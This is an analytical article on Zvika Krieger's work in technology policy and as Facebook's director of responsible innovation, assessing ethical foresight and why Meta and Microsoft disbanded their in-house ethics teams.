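# Zvika Krieger on responsible technology, AI ethics and ethics teams inside companies

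## From government to Facebook: Krieger's work on technology policy before 2020

Zvika Krieger is a technology policy specialist who was director of responsible innovation at Facebook (now Meta) from 2020 to 2022. Before that he had been a journalist, an adviser at the Pentagon and the US State Department, the State Department's first representative to Silicon Valley, and an executive at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. Throughout his work on company ethics, he considers what a technology company can do to find a product's harms before launch, and how far the public can rely on the employees the company pays to look for them.

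Krieger's views are interesting largely because of his career. As a diplomat, he had to persuade companies with no money to offer them. At the Forum, he helped run a centre where companies and governments drafted policy together, and he then went to work for one of those companies, Facebook. However, he has published less than that record might suggest, and the evidence for the years before 2020 is mostly biographies, press releases and a few interviews.

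Responsible innovation is the practice of considering a technology's effects on society while designing it, and changing the design accordingly. A company that studies the likely effects but ships the same product regardless of what it finds isn't practicing responsible innovation, however good its research. An in-house ethics team is a group of employees whose job is to find and reduce the harms their company's products may cause. Self-governance is a wider term for the rules and checks that companies set for themselves, as opposed to those the law imposes.

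A company can practise self-governance without any ethics team. Modern Diplomacy's *How to Design Responsible Technology* (2019) quotes an example from a statement that Sabrina Ross, Uber's global head of marketplace policy, made about a Forum report. She said Uber had "baked five principles" into the way it develops products, so that the design of its marketplace would stay "accountable to these principles". In that statement, she did not specify who outside Uber, if anyone, could hold the company to them.

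### A diplomat without a budget

Krieger worked on the Middle East before he worked on technology. According to a conference biography from Stanford Law School, he was a journalist for almost a decade, reporting on most of the Arab world for Newsweek from Egypt and Lebanon and covering foreign policy for The Atlantic. He later led the relaunch of the Center for Middle East Peace. At the Defense Department he advised Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary, and his work as a strategist there included Middle East strategy, climate change and emerging technology. At the State Department he set up an innovation lab in Washington.

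Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, came up with the idea for the Silicon Valley post. Krieger told Nextgov that big companies were affecting foreign policy more than most of the countries where the United States has a full embassy, and that nobody at State had the job of building relationships with them (*State Department's One-Man Mission to Scout Silicon Valley*, 2016). Blinken told the journalist Adam Lashinsky, "We want to know what's coming around the corner" (*What the State Department Can Learn from Silicon Valley*, 2016). The department sent Krieger west for a one-year trial, without a formal office. Part of his assignment was to find out whether the department should be there and whether companies would talk to it.

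The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had come to Silicon Valley to buy things. Krieger told Nextgov he had "zero budget", but he could bring people together. He would point companies towards a problem such as the refugee crisis, share the State Department's experience on the ground, help them test their ideas against it, and let them choose the solution that suited them best. "And then we get out of the way," he said. His examples included work with Airbnb on refugee resettlement, Google's Chromebooks for refugee camps in Europe, and free courses from the online education company Coursera, through which more than 1,000 refugees had earned certificates.

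Aidpreneur's podcast interview *Representing The U.S. Department Of State In Silicon Valley With Zvika Krieger*, from around the start of 2017, has more on how this went. The host's notes paraphrase as much as they quote, so the wording may not be Krieger's. They describe a Stanford workshop on the refugee crisis with no keynote speeches. The participants used design thinking, a method in which designers start from users' needs and quickly build rough prototypes. Lashinsky had already called Krieger a fan of the method. At the end, the department announced that it had no money for any of the ideas, and companies volunteered anyway. When Krieger proposed to follow up over the coming months, they replied that they could do it in a week.

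According to the notes, companies told Krieger that they were in "a war for talent" and that their best engineers wanted to work on hard global problems, so lending those engineers to the State Department helped to keep them happy. Some efforts failed. After one early session, the developers went back to their day jobs because nobody was responsible for keeping the project going, and the department concluded that it needed people in that role.

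This is Krieger's own account of his programme, and the results in it are mostly what companies supplied, with little on how much that helped. Still, it shows that before he worked for a company, he had learned to persuade companies by finding a reason they already had to say yes. This was comparatively easy with refugees, because nobody at Google or Coursera had to give up a feature or delay a launch to help. Asking a company to change its own product because it might hurt someone is a much less welcome request, and there is no sign in these interviews that Krieger was making it yet.

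By December 2016, Krieger was following several technology trends, including artificial intelligence, blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party controls) and gene editing. He told Nextgov that bots and trolls were starting to disrupt elections abroad. He asked how the US government should compete, and whether it should build its own bots or ignore the problem. In the published conversation, he did not ask what social media companies might change about the platforms on which the bots ran.

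### Writing policy with the companies in the room

In October 2016 Krieger's next employer, the World Economic Forum, announced a nearby office in San Francisco called the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. It opened the following March, as Cheney reported in *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'* (2017). "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the present wave of technologies that connect the physical, digital and biological worlds. Murat Sönmez, the former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who led the centre, made the case for it in a Reuters story published by Fortune, *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016). He said that many of the rules in force were older than the internet and that "Policy-makers don't know what to do." He planned for 50 to 60 people and about ten projects by the end of 2017, with fellows from industry,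 universities and governments making up around half the staff.

The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) presented the centre as a place where officials could work with the people building new technology. It said that no such place existed and that governments had responded to new technology inconsistently, regulating some areas heavily and hardly touching others. The centre's guiding idea was "agile governance", which European Business Review's *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* (2018) defined as policymaking that is "adaptive, human-centered, inclusive and sustainable". The definition was based on the premise that making policy is no longer a job for governments alone.

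A government that joined the centre generally promised to try out its policy tools in its own territory and appointed a fellow to work on one of the project teams, an arrangement Workplace Insight (2018) compared to a diplomatic posting. Companies joined as partners or members. Officials, company staff, academics and civil society groups would generally draft a policy together, a government or business would pilot it, and the centre would offer the result to other countries. For example, Brazil and Denmark joined a project on connected devices, while the United Arab Emirates signed up to develop a "future-flexible" national data protocol, according to the World Economic Forum's *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018).

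The number of companies grew from 38 in January 2018 to 61 that June and more than 80 the following January. Amazon Web Services, Netflix and Visa were among those that joined later. By then, according to the World Economic Forum (2019), the centre had helped Rwanda write what the Forum called the world's first agile drone regulation, and had produced blockchain toolkits for executives and a safety protocol for industrial devices. It was also preparing guidelines for governments' own use of AI, which the United Kingdom and other countries were due to pilot. Work on AI rules continued after Krieger left. *Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI* (World Economic Forum, 2020) describes a pilot project with New Zealand.

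It is hard to tell how good this work was, because these are the Forum's descriptions of its own projects, and they cover who had joined and what was about to start much more fully than what happened once a policy was in use. The argument for involving companies is that they know things about their technology that officials don't, but they also have a stake in how strict the rules are. A commitment to "multistakeholder" drafting doesn't settle who gives way when companies' interests conflict with the public's. Governments have nevertheless stayed interested. Onyeagoro (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Forum was planning five more centres, in France, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and India.

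Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the World Economic Forum's work on AI, thought regulation of AI was unlikely and expected standard setting by government and industry to work best, according to Business Insider's *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*. She and Krieger were colleagues at the Forum, but that doesn't mean he shared her view.

### What Krieger himself said at the Forum

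Krieger co-led the San Francisco centre, according to his Stanford Law School biography. He also sat on the World Economic Forum's Executive Committee and launched centres in 13 countries, according to *Zvika Krieger*, a profile on the Forum's website. His opinions are less clear, because the Forum's announcements of 2018 and 2019 quote Sönmez, the Forum's founder Klaus Schwab, and several project heads and government ministers, but never Krieger.

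Of the writing on the World Economic Forum's site, the unsigned introduction to *9 reasons to be optimistic about tech in 2020* is the most likely to be Krieger's own. An author page on the Forum's Japanese site lists the article under his name, which suggests that he wrote the introduction or at least put the collection together, but doesn't prove it. Eight other people, all experts or fellows of the centre and its branches, signed the nine predictions that follow (one contributor wrote two), on subjects from rare diseases to blockchain in farming.

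If he did write the introduction, he was hopeful. It predicts that some of the most-hyped technologies will "reach full maturity" in 2020 and begin to deliver on their promise. It says that companies will profit, but that the technologies are revolutionary because they can help with problems in areas such as education and health. It doesn't mention harm. His colleagues wrote the cautious passages. Eddan Katz, who worked on AI at the centre, wrote of an "urgent need" for governance and accountability in educational AI, and Shubhangi Poddar of the Indian centre mentioned diagnostic errors and privacy. But an introduction to a list of reasons for optimism is bound to be optimistic, so it is weak evidence of his views.

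Krieger also published an essay in WIRED in January 2020. He evidently kept some of the centre's ideas when he left. After joining Facebook, he recorded a podcast, Digital Mindfulness' *Emerging Tech & Responsible Innovation with Zvika Krieger*. Its notes list the rise of agile governance among the main themes, along with the claim that governance matters as much as technical foresight. However, these are the host's headings, and the notes don't include the arguments behind them.

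### The backlash, and the first ethics hires

As the centre grew, the reputation of the companies it worked with worsened. In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not consented. A personality quiz app had collected information on the people who installed it and on their friends, which Facebook allowed at the time. Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, testified before Congress that April, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion.

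The episode shows why people began to talk about design. The app collected the data through a feature that Facebook had built on purpose, so nobody had to break in. Before Facebook released that feature to developers, someone could have asked what a dishonest developer might do with it.

Companies began to appoint people to work on ethics. In early 2019 Paula Goldman had just joined the software company Salesforce, the first company to appoint a "chief ethical and humane use officer", according to Devex's *Ethics and technology*. Other companies may well have had staff doing similar work under different titles. Goldman came from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, where she had led a group that helped technologists build responsibility into their products. Devex attributed the new discussion of privacy, bias and security in Silicon Valley partly to the previous year's revelations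 about Facebook. Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other institutions, said that companies could not bring about responsible technology alone and that the people it affects were often missing from the discussion.

By then, Facebook's leaders were saying publicly that they had been too slow to foresee problems. At the company's 2019 developer conference, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer said Facebook had learned painful lessons and had to get better at anticipating misuse of "every new thing we build".

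Axios recalled that speech in *Scoop*, which broke the news of Krieger's appointment as director of responsible innovation in February 2020. It attributed the hire to Facebook's "many scandals" and growing attention from regulators. It didn't name Cambridge Analytica, so linking that affair to the job is an inference, though a reasonable one. Facebook told Axios in a statement that Krieger would support its teams from very early in the development of new technologies, to "anticipate and minimize potential harm", and would oversee training.

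Krieger was to help manage the team, which was already developing methods, tools and training for the company's product teams (the engineers, designers and managers who build a particular product or feature). Axios described the team as growing in size and importance. Krieger and the team, whose job was to question Facebook's designs, reported to Margaret Stewart, the vice president of product design.

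## Finding harms before launch: Krieger's case at Facebook, 2020 to 2022

Facebook said little in public about Krieger's team during his first year. He described its work on 6 April 2021, on a panel about how large organisations can practise responsible innovation. The public part lasted half an hour and the speakers then continued in private, according to the World Economic Forum's *Transformation in Action*. Ina Fried, who moderated the panel, reported his remarks in Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud*. Her short article is the best record in writing of the case he made while he worked at Facebook.

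Krieger said his team included people with backgrounds in anthropology, sociology, neuroscience, human rights, civil rights and law. They practised ethical foresight, structured work before launch to predict how a product could be misused or cause unintended harm. He argued this work has to start early enough to ask whether the company should build the product at all, and that a check a week before launch is too late. He also said starting early often saves time, and that the worst outcome is to discover a harm only after launch.

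### The argument on the panel

Krieger's main goal was to reach product teams early enough to ask whether their product should exist. If so, they could look for ways people might misuse it and try to prevent that misuse. Margaret Stewart, who later became his boss at Facebook, had raised the same question before he arrived, in a 2018 talk called *Able, allowed, should*. She said that designers think a lot about what they are able and allowed to build, and need to think just as much about what they should build. She also wanted them to plan for "misuse cases" as well as use cases.

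Starting early helps because a plan is easier to change than a finished product. Some evidence for this comes from a review of AI research proposals at Stanford University, described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). Applicants for certain grants had to name their project's main risks to society and explain how they would reduce them. For example, researchers building an AI to keep students enrolled might notice that it could favour the students who are easiest to keep, and plan to test for that. A panel of academics responded, and the researchers received no money until they completed the process. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered said that it influenced their project's design. That figure relies on the researchers' own judgement, and these were academic projects with no launch date or customers, but it suggests that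 people will change a plan if someone questions it early enough.

However, nobody knows much early on about how people will use the product. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the dilemma that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that changing it is expensive by the time they are obvious. Stewart conceded in her talk that designers sometimes see a system's effects only when people use it at scale. Facebook was planning to test augmented reality glasses in 2021, partly to learn what people expected of a device that might record the world around it. Krieger was right that a team can change its mind most easily early on, but it may not yet have the information that would give it a reason to.

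His second point was that if a product is a week from launch and someone asks, "hey, can you do an ethics check on this", "that's not a real engagement". He said the same of a "box-checking exercise". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this kind of work on AI, and its findings support him. Staff who had to fit into a product team's schedule often managed only a superficial check for bias, and many feared that their work was becoming a formality. But the paper links that fear to a general shortage of time, staff and money, so an early review can also become a formality if nobody has time to think about the answers.

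Late checks are still useful because they examine the product people will actually get. Facebook's privacy and safety teams reviewed products before launch, according to Stewart (2021) in *Breadth & depth*. So Krieger's objection works against relying on late checks alone, which may be all he meant.

Krieger's claim about time is the hardest to assess. "Considering potential harms doesn't have to slow teams down," he said. "In fact, it often saves them time down the road." This is plausible, since dropping a feature from a plan is usually easier than withdrawing it from millions of users, but Axios reported no example or figure. Software engineers have long believed something similar about ordinary faults, that they become much harder to fix the longer they remain. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) tested that belief on 171 commercial projects, and the overwhelming majority of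 its results showed no significant increase in the time needed.

The comparison is loose. All 171 projects used the same development method, and a feature that hurts some users, unlike most bugs, may be popular with others and earn the company money. Delay could therefore matter more for harms than for bugs. Still, the result is a good reason to want evidence for the time savings.

It also matters who saves the time. A product team loses two weeks now if it spends them on a review, while the benefit may go to whoever maintains the product two years later. Deng and colleagues found that leadership often resists responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. And if the answer to Krieger's first question is no, the team loses its product, and the time saved is unlikely to make up for that.

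Krieger said that "the worst-case scenario is not realizing the potential harm until after launch". Stewart described such a case in a 2018 talk. Facebook learned from research in India that some women wanted to upload profile photos but feared that strangers would download them and use them for stalking or harassment. Facebook then offered an optional guard for profile pictures, and other people were 75% less likely to copy a picture that displayed it. Stewart thought the company had reacted well but needed to get better at having such protections ready from the start.

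Those women would have been better off if Facebook had thought of this earlier, so Krieger's point holds for the case he named. But it is worse when a company learns of a harm before launch and launches anyway. Foresight protects against that only if someone who takes the warning seriously also has the power to act on it.

### Advice without a veto

Neither Krieger's reported remarks nor Stewart's 2021 article says that the team could block a launch. Axios called the team a resource for the whole company, and Stewart described it as helping and encouraging product teams. Neither source names a product that Facebook abandoned on the team's advice. Krieger could ask whether Facebook should build something, but the published descriptions suggest that someone else made the decision.

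Use of the team also seems to have been largely voluntary. Stewart describes a typical case in which a product team comes to the responsible innovation team for support. Bernstein and colleagues tied their own review to funding because voluntary checklists, drop-in sessions and product reviews reach only the people who choose to use them. The Stanford funder kept the final decision on each grant, but no applicant could skip the review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition of something else teams want, such as permission to hire. Without such a condition, teams that expect awkward questions about their products have the least reason to ask for help.

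People may speak more openly to advisers who can't cancel a project, and come to them sooner. Krieger wanted colleagues to know that his team wasn't just a roadblock. If he had held a veto, more teams might have waited until the final week before launch to show him their products. But a company whose advisers have no veto needs another way to stop a product, and the advisers' concerns have to reach whoever can stop it. Stewart didn't explain how that would happen if a product team rejected the advice.

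Fried raised a broader doubt, that a habit of self-criticism "can come hard inside a huge successful corporation". She gave the example of Google, which had created a team to study the ethics of AI and then pushed out some of its members. That dispute became public, but if a Facebook manager ignored one of Krieger's advisers in a design meeting, people outside the company would probably never know.

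### How the team worked, according to Facebook

Stewart's article of June 2021 gives the fullest description of the team's method. It is the company's own description, written by an executive who had helped found the team and wanted to explain why she was optimistic about it. The article describes what was supposed to happen and includes no results.

The process began when a product team asked for help early in its design work. The team could come to office hours or take part in a more formal session called a Foresight Workshop. Over time, the two teams worked out which of the ten Responsible Innovation Dimensions mattered most for the product. The dimensions were safety, well-being, autonomy, voice, privacy and data protection, fairness and inclusion, constructive discourse, civic engagement, economic security and environmental sustainability. Facebook had drawn on documents such as the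 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write the list, and consulted ethicists and experts on civil and human rights. Teams also used the list to set priorities and review designs.

Krieger's team then brought in specialists in those subjects, such as privacy, safety or the responsible use of AI. Stewart compared her generalists to a family doctor, who focuses on prevention and refers patients to specialists when necessary. Employees could comment from their own experience through a group called the Inclusive Product Council. The team also invited outsiders. A workshop might include a philosopher, a filmmaker and an academic alongside people from communities the product could affect. Together they looked for possible harms and planned how to reduce them.

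Inviting affected communities is the most unusual part, if it happened regularly. Deng and colleagues found that companies typically involve users after settling the main features. Stewart doesn't say how often community members attended, or what happened when they objected to a plan.

When a problem had no clean solution, the team helped colleagues to question their assumptions about who would be affected, and to set criteria to apply to every such decision. Stewart's 2018 talk gives an example from before the team existed. During floods in Peru in 2017, humanitarian organisations asked for help from Facebook, which had data on where people were and where they were moving. Sharing the data might save lives, but people might also see it as surveillance. Facebook later agreed to give aid organisations anonymised, aggregated data during disasters, but Stewart said this didn't remove the privacy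 concerns.

Under the ten Dimensions, that is a conflict between safety and privacy. The list can help a team notice the conflict, but it doesn't rank the values, so the team still has to choose. The list also leaves out the company's own interests. In 2018 Stewart named profit as one of Facebook's motives and said it could conflict with the good of society, although she believed the two aligned in the long run. In her 2021 article, she doesn't describe what the team did when a safer design would earn less.

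The team's size must also have limited its work. It had about two dozen members when Meta closed it in 2022, according to Taylor (2022) in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. Stewart wrote that the team was still working to extend its support to all product teams, so some products presumably went without it.

Google had a similar programme, in which Lange, Keeling and colleagues ran more than 50 workshops over two years. They describe it in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) and, like Krieger, argue that review boards mostly act too late to influence the original idea. In the workshops, engineers first discuss the values behind their work. They then role-play a story about their technology 5 or 10 years in the future, practise weighing values against each other, and write down "responsibility objectives".

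Facebook's team and Google's workshops differed mainly in their aim. The team supplied expertise that product teams lacked, while the workshops were meant to make engineers see ethics as part of their own job. Google's objectives could also go into a product's written requirements or a team's formal goals, where a manager might later check on them. But the workshops, like Facebook's team, were advisory, and Lange and colleagues present them as an addition to compulsory reviews. They argue for the method but don't measure whether it works.

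### COVID-19 products and Facebook Dating

Early in the pandemic, the team wrote guidance for colleagues designing products related to COVID-19. According to Stewart, the team wanted them to consider, among other things, misinformation about the virus, whether profiteers could exploit a tool, and whether a feature might be unintentionally offensive or insensitive.

Suppose a product team is building a page where neighbours can offer each other help. Someone could use it to sell masks at ten times the normal price, so the designers might ban sales or make them easy to report. Someone else could offer a fake cure, so the page might need moderators and a link to official advice. A cheerful animation that appears after every post would be horrible for a person asking for help with a dying parent. These problems take no special expertise to understand, but a team in a hurry could easily miss them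 all. Written guidance is also quick to use and can reach far more teams than a workshop, but Stewart doesn't mention any product that changed because of the guidance.

The second example is more specific, but the evidence is second-hand. According to PC Gamer, The Wall Street Journal reported that the team had advised Facebook Dating not to include a filter for race. Neowin's *Facebook dismantles its 'Responsible Innovation' team, but will remain 'safe and ethical'* gives a weaker version of the Journal's report, in which the team was "involved in the decision". Neither version shows that the advice was decisive, or that Krieger gave it. Facebook launched Dating in the United States in September 2019, several months before he joined, so the advice may predate him.

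There were good reasons to oppose the filter. Several dating platforms let users exclude entire ethnic groups, and discrimination can put people off dating altogether, according to Axios' *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (2019). But the dating app Hinge has kept an ethnicity preference. It argues that some people of colour want a partner who shares their background, and that without the option they would have to search through mostly people who don't.

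Both sides can appeal to fairness and inclusion, and Hinge can appeal to autonomy as well. Inviting members of the affected communities would have been useful here, but they might well have disagreed with each other. Facebook could easily predict that some people would use a race filter to exclude others, but foresight couldn't settle whether that harm outweighed the benefit to people looking for someone of their own background. The company also probably gave up little by leaving one filter out of a new service, much less than it would have by dropping a popular feature. The example is therefore weak evidence of how the team fared when its advice called for a larger sacrifice.

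### The business case in the podcasts

Krieger gave two podcast interviews in 2021. The first, with Digital Mindfulness, came out the day before the panel and covered how governments around the world try to balance innovation with society's needs. The show's notes include the insight that innovation is coming from emerging countries. The second, CanCGSF's *The Case for Pro-Human Tech and How We Get There* (2021), came out in July. CanCGSF is Canada's consulate general in San Francisco. Krieger and the host, Rana Sarkar, discussed Krieger's career, diplomacy with technology companies, and the biases inherent in product decisions. Neither show's page has a transcript.

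The July description also says that they discussed how products' effects on society are "an existential risk for Big Tech companies like Facebook". This is the show's wording, and Krieger may have put it differently. The risk here is to the company itself. If its products do enough damage, users and employees may leave, or governments may restrict what it can do. That would give even a selfish company a reason to look for harms early. It would also fit Krieger's habit, from his State Department days, of looking for reasons companies already had for saying yes.

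The argument is useful inside a company. Deng and colleagues found that staff often appeal to reputation and long-term profit to win support for responsible AI work, though several of the studies they reviewed include warnings that doing this too much turns the work into branding. "Existential" looks too strong for Facebook, which had survived the Cambridge Analytica affair and a $5 billion fine. The argument also covers only harms that end up hurting the company. A product could seriously harm a small group of people in a country where Facebook earns very little, and its business might not suffer.

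## The closing of Meta's team and the limits of in-house ethics, 2022 onwards

In July 2022 Meta reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and by September its shares had lost more than half their value since the start of the year. Taylor recalled that Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink and that the company would have to "get more done with fewer resources". That September The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded the responsible innovation team. Krieger had left earlier that year, according to Engadget's summary of the story, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*, which gave no reason for his departure.

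Meta told the Journal that it remained committed to the team's goals. Android Central reported in *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical* that most of the two dozen members would continue similar work in "more issue-specific teams", though they had no guarantee of a job. Eric Porterfield, a Meta spokesman, told CNET that the work was "more of a priority than ever, not less", in a statement reproduced in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. He said Meta was moving experts directly into its priority product areas and had more people working on responsible innovation inside product teams than two years earlier.

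Six months later, in the spring of 2023, Meta told Fortune that most of the former members were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). But Meta no longer had a single group that any product team could consult about any kind of concern. Porterfield gave no headcount and didn't name the priority areas, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a low-priority product still got help.

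### Krieger's explanation

The outlets that summarised the Journal's story, including Engadget and Android Central, included no comment from Krieger, though he may have given the Journal one. His explanation appeared that November in a Fortune newsletter by Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*. Vanham had worked with him at the World Economic Forum. Krieger pointed to the economy, saying that once a company cuts spending, "there's a higher bar" for how much impact such teams are having. He added that Meta still had thousands of employees in areas such as privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because "no one wants to be on a platform with toxic speech".

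Krieger had left before the closure, so this is a well-informed opinion rather than an inside account. It is also hard to reconcile with Porterfield's account. If Meta had more people working on responsible innovation than before, it hadn't cut the work to save money. The team was also cheap. Even at $500,000 each, two dozen people would have cost $12 million a year, or about 0.1% of the $10 billion Meta was investing in the metaverse, its project to build shared virtual worlds. Closing a team but keeping most of its members saves even less. Falling revenue probably explains why Meta's managers were deciding which teams they needed that summer, and Krieger's "higher bar" may explain why they decided to close this one.

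Some kinds of ethics work can meet that standard much more easily than others. A team that removes hate speech can count the posts it removes, but if Krieger's team talked designers out of a harmful feature in the first week, there was nothing to count. His advice to step in early made the problem worse, because the earlier a team acts, the less evidence its success leaves. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, observed that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch, so even the clearest successes tend to stay private.

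His remark about toxic speech also implies that companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who don't use their products. Users complain about abuse and may leave, which gives a company a reason to pay for moderation. They are less likely to complain about harm to others, and non-users can't threaten to leave. Emanuel Moss, then a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, gave an example in Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*: a ride-share company knows a lot about how its customers respond to a product change, but very little about people who rely on public transport and never use the service, even if its cars are changing their neighbourhood.

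Together, Krieger's two points suggest that a company will keep paying for work on harms its customers can see and dislike, but will treat anticipating harms to everyone else as optional. He didn't draw that conclusion in Fortune and may not accept it.

Even the areas he listed have proved less secure than his remark implied. Privacy staff had regulators as well as users behind them. Work on misinformation and hate speech had less protection, and user demand for it was partly a matter of what the platform's owner thought users wanted. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, and Zuckerberg said there had been "too much censorship".

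### Taneja's reply

Vanham and colleagues also report a harsher view than Krieger's, from Hemant Taneja. He runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst and chaired Responsible Innovation Labs, which promotes responsible innovation among start-ups. Taneja said that at companies like Meta "the right guidance, governance, and business model wasn't followed early on", so their efforts were "reactive". He meant early in the life of the company, whereas Krieger had argued for starting early in the life of a product. Facebook was already 14 years old when Stewart set up the team in 2018.

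He was right about the origins. That was the year of the Cambridge Analytica revelations, and Facebook's separate Responsible AI group began similarly. According to an article in a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Schroepfer asked for a team to examine the effects of the company's algorithms on society after the scandal, when Zuckerberg was already apologising in public. Such origins were normal in the industry. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics, formally or as a personal mission, at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and nearly all of them named outside pressure as a primary reason their roles existed. A reactive start can't by itself explain why Meta closed its team in 2022, though it suggests that such a team is vulnerable once the company's leaders have something else to worry about.

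The complaint about the business model is more fundamental. At a seminar described in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Moss said that many of technology's most intractable effects on society come from "products that work exactly as intended". If a social network makes money by holding people's attention, and doing so harms them, two dozen advisers won't fix the problem by running workshops.

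Taneja's alternative is less convincing. He named two companies in his own portfolio, the payments company Stripe and the health care company Transcarent, as businesses that "don't have to choose between impact and return", and he makes money if people believe this. A payments company can earn fees from a dishonest merchant, and somebody there has to decide whether to turn the fees down.

Investors also create much of the pressure on young companies to grow. Metcalf and colleagues heard that this pressure often undermined people who wanted to put ethics first, and that companies could become enormous before they began to discuss ethics. By then the discussion was mostly about avoiding risk to the company. Founders who follow Taneja's advice will need investors who can tolerate slower growth, and he is better placed to provide them than Krieger was.

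### What ethics staff told researchers

Krieger and Taneja were both generalising from their own experience. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with other people who did this work. Sanna Ali, the lead author, contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, of whom 21 had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The companies had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Many people declined an interview because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed wouldn't let Ali record them.

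Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly but struggled with launch deadlines. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders wanted frequent releases, so suggestions that meant delay were easy to ignore. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would stand up for the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Interviewees had better experiences when a product team consulted them at the idea stage, which supports Krieger's case for starting early. But teams often came to them near the end, when there was little time left to change anything.

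In the interviews, his "higher bar" appears as a demand for numbers. One doctoral student had interned at a company whose business depended on engagement, or how much people use a product. His job was to find evidence that leaving a harm alone would cost the company more money than adding friction to the product to reduce it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company kept favouring engagement.

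Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews and observation in Silicon Valley. They listed six tensions in ethics work, including that its effects often don't fit the measures technology companies use, and that staff could argue more easily for limiting a harm than for doing users some good. "There's no metric for ethics," Moss told Marketplace, although most of the people he and his colleagues spoke with wanted one.

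This makes Krieger's remark harder to interpret. A team may fail to show impact because it has little or because nobody knows how to measure it, and a manager looking at a budget may not be able to tell which. Facebook told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021) that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric", and that people developing its apps had goals for safety as well as engagement. That is somewhat reassuring, but having several goals doesn't determine which one employees put first in the week before a launch.

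Frequent reorganisation was the third obstacle Ali and colleagues identified. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff who couldn't order a change had to know whom to ask and who would listen, and they lost some of those relationships with every reshuffle. Krieger's team, which had no reported veto, presumably relied on similar relationships. In the summer of 2022 Meta also folded its Responsible AI group into a team called Social Impact. It later broke up that group as well, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*.

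All this left individuals to take the risk of objecting. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to be the whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem surfaced around a launch. Interviewees said people from marginalised groups often felt such pressure more.

Ali and colleagues interviewed only 25 people, so their study can't show how common these problems were, and they didn't measure whether any product became safer. People with a grievance may have been more eager to talk, while non-disclosure agreements may have silenced some of those with the worst stories. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about these teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests a problem for teams that wait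 for others to come to them.

The interviews show that managers did ask for proof of impact, which supports Krieger. But Metcalf and colleagues had heard in 2019, before the big job cuts, that ethics staff felt pressure to avoid anything that would hurt profits. The economy made an existing demand harsher, but the demand came from how companies made money and rewarded their employees, which is closer to Taneja's diagnosis.

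### A central team, or specialists in every product team

There is a good case for what Porterfield said Meta was doing. A specialist who sits with a product team hears about ideas as they come up, which is what Krieger wanted. This arrangement can also reach more products. When Ali asked a director at a large technology company whether he had ever consulted its fairness team, he said small teams couldn't keep auditing every product. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had publicly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

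It matters whom the specialist works for, because an adviser who reports to the head of a product and wants it delayed has to say so to their own boss. "Issue-specific" teams have a different weakness, because someone must recognise the issue before the team can exist. Krieger's generalists were useful partly because they could notice a problem that nobody was yet responsible for.

Microsoft made a similar change in two steps. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* described them, drawing on a leaked recording. The company's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and transferred most of the others. John Montgomery, a vice president, told employees that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with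 more of the work moving into individual product teams. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023.

Krieger's explanation only partly fits this case. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs, but it had also invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and Montgomery gave speed as the reason. Even a rich company may decide it can't spare the time for an ethics team when it has a rival to beat.

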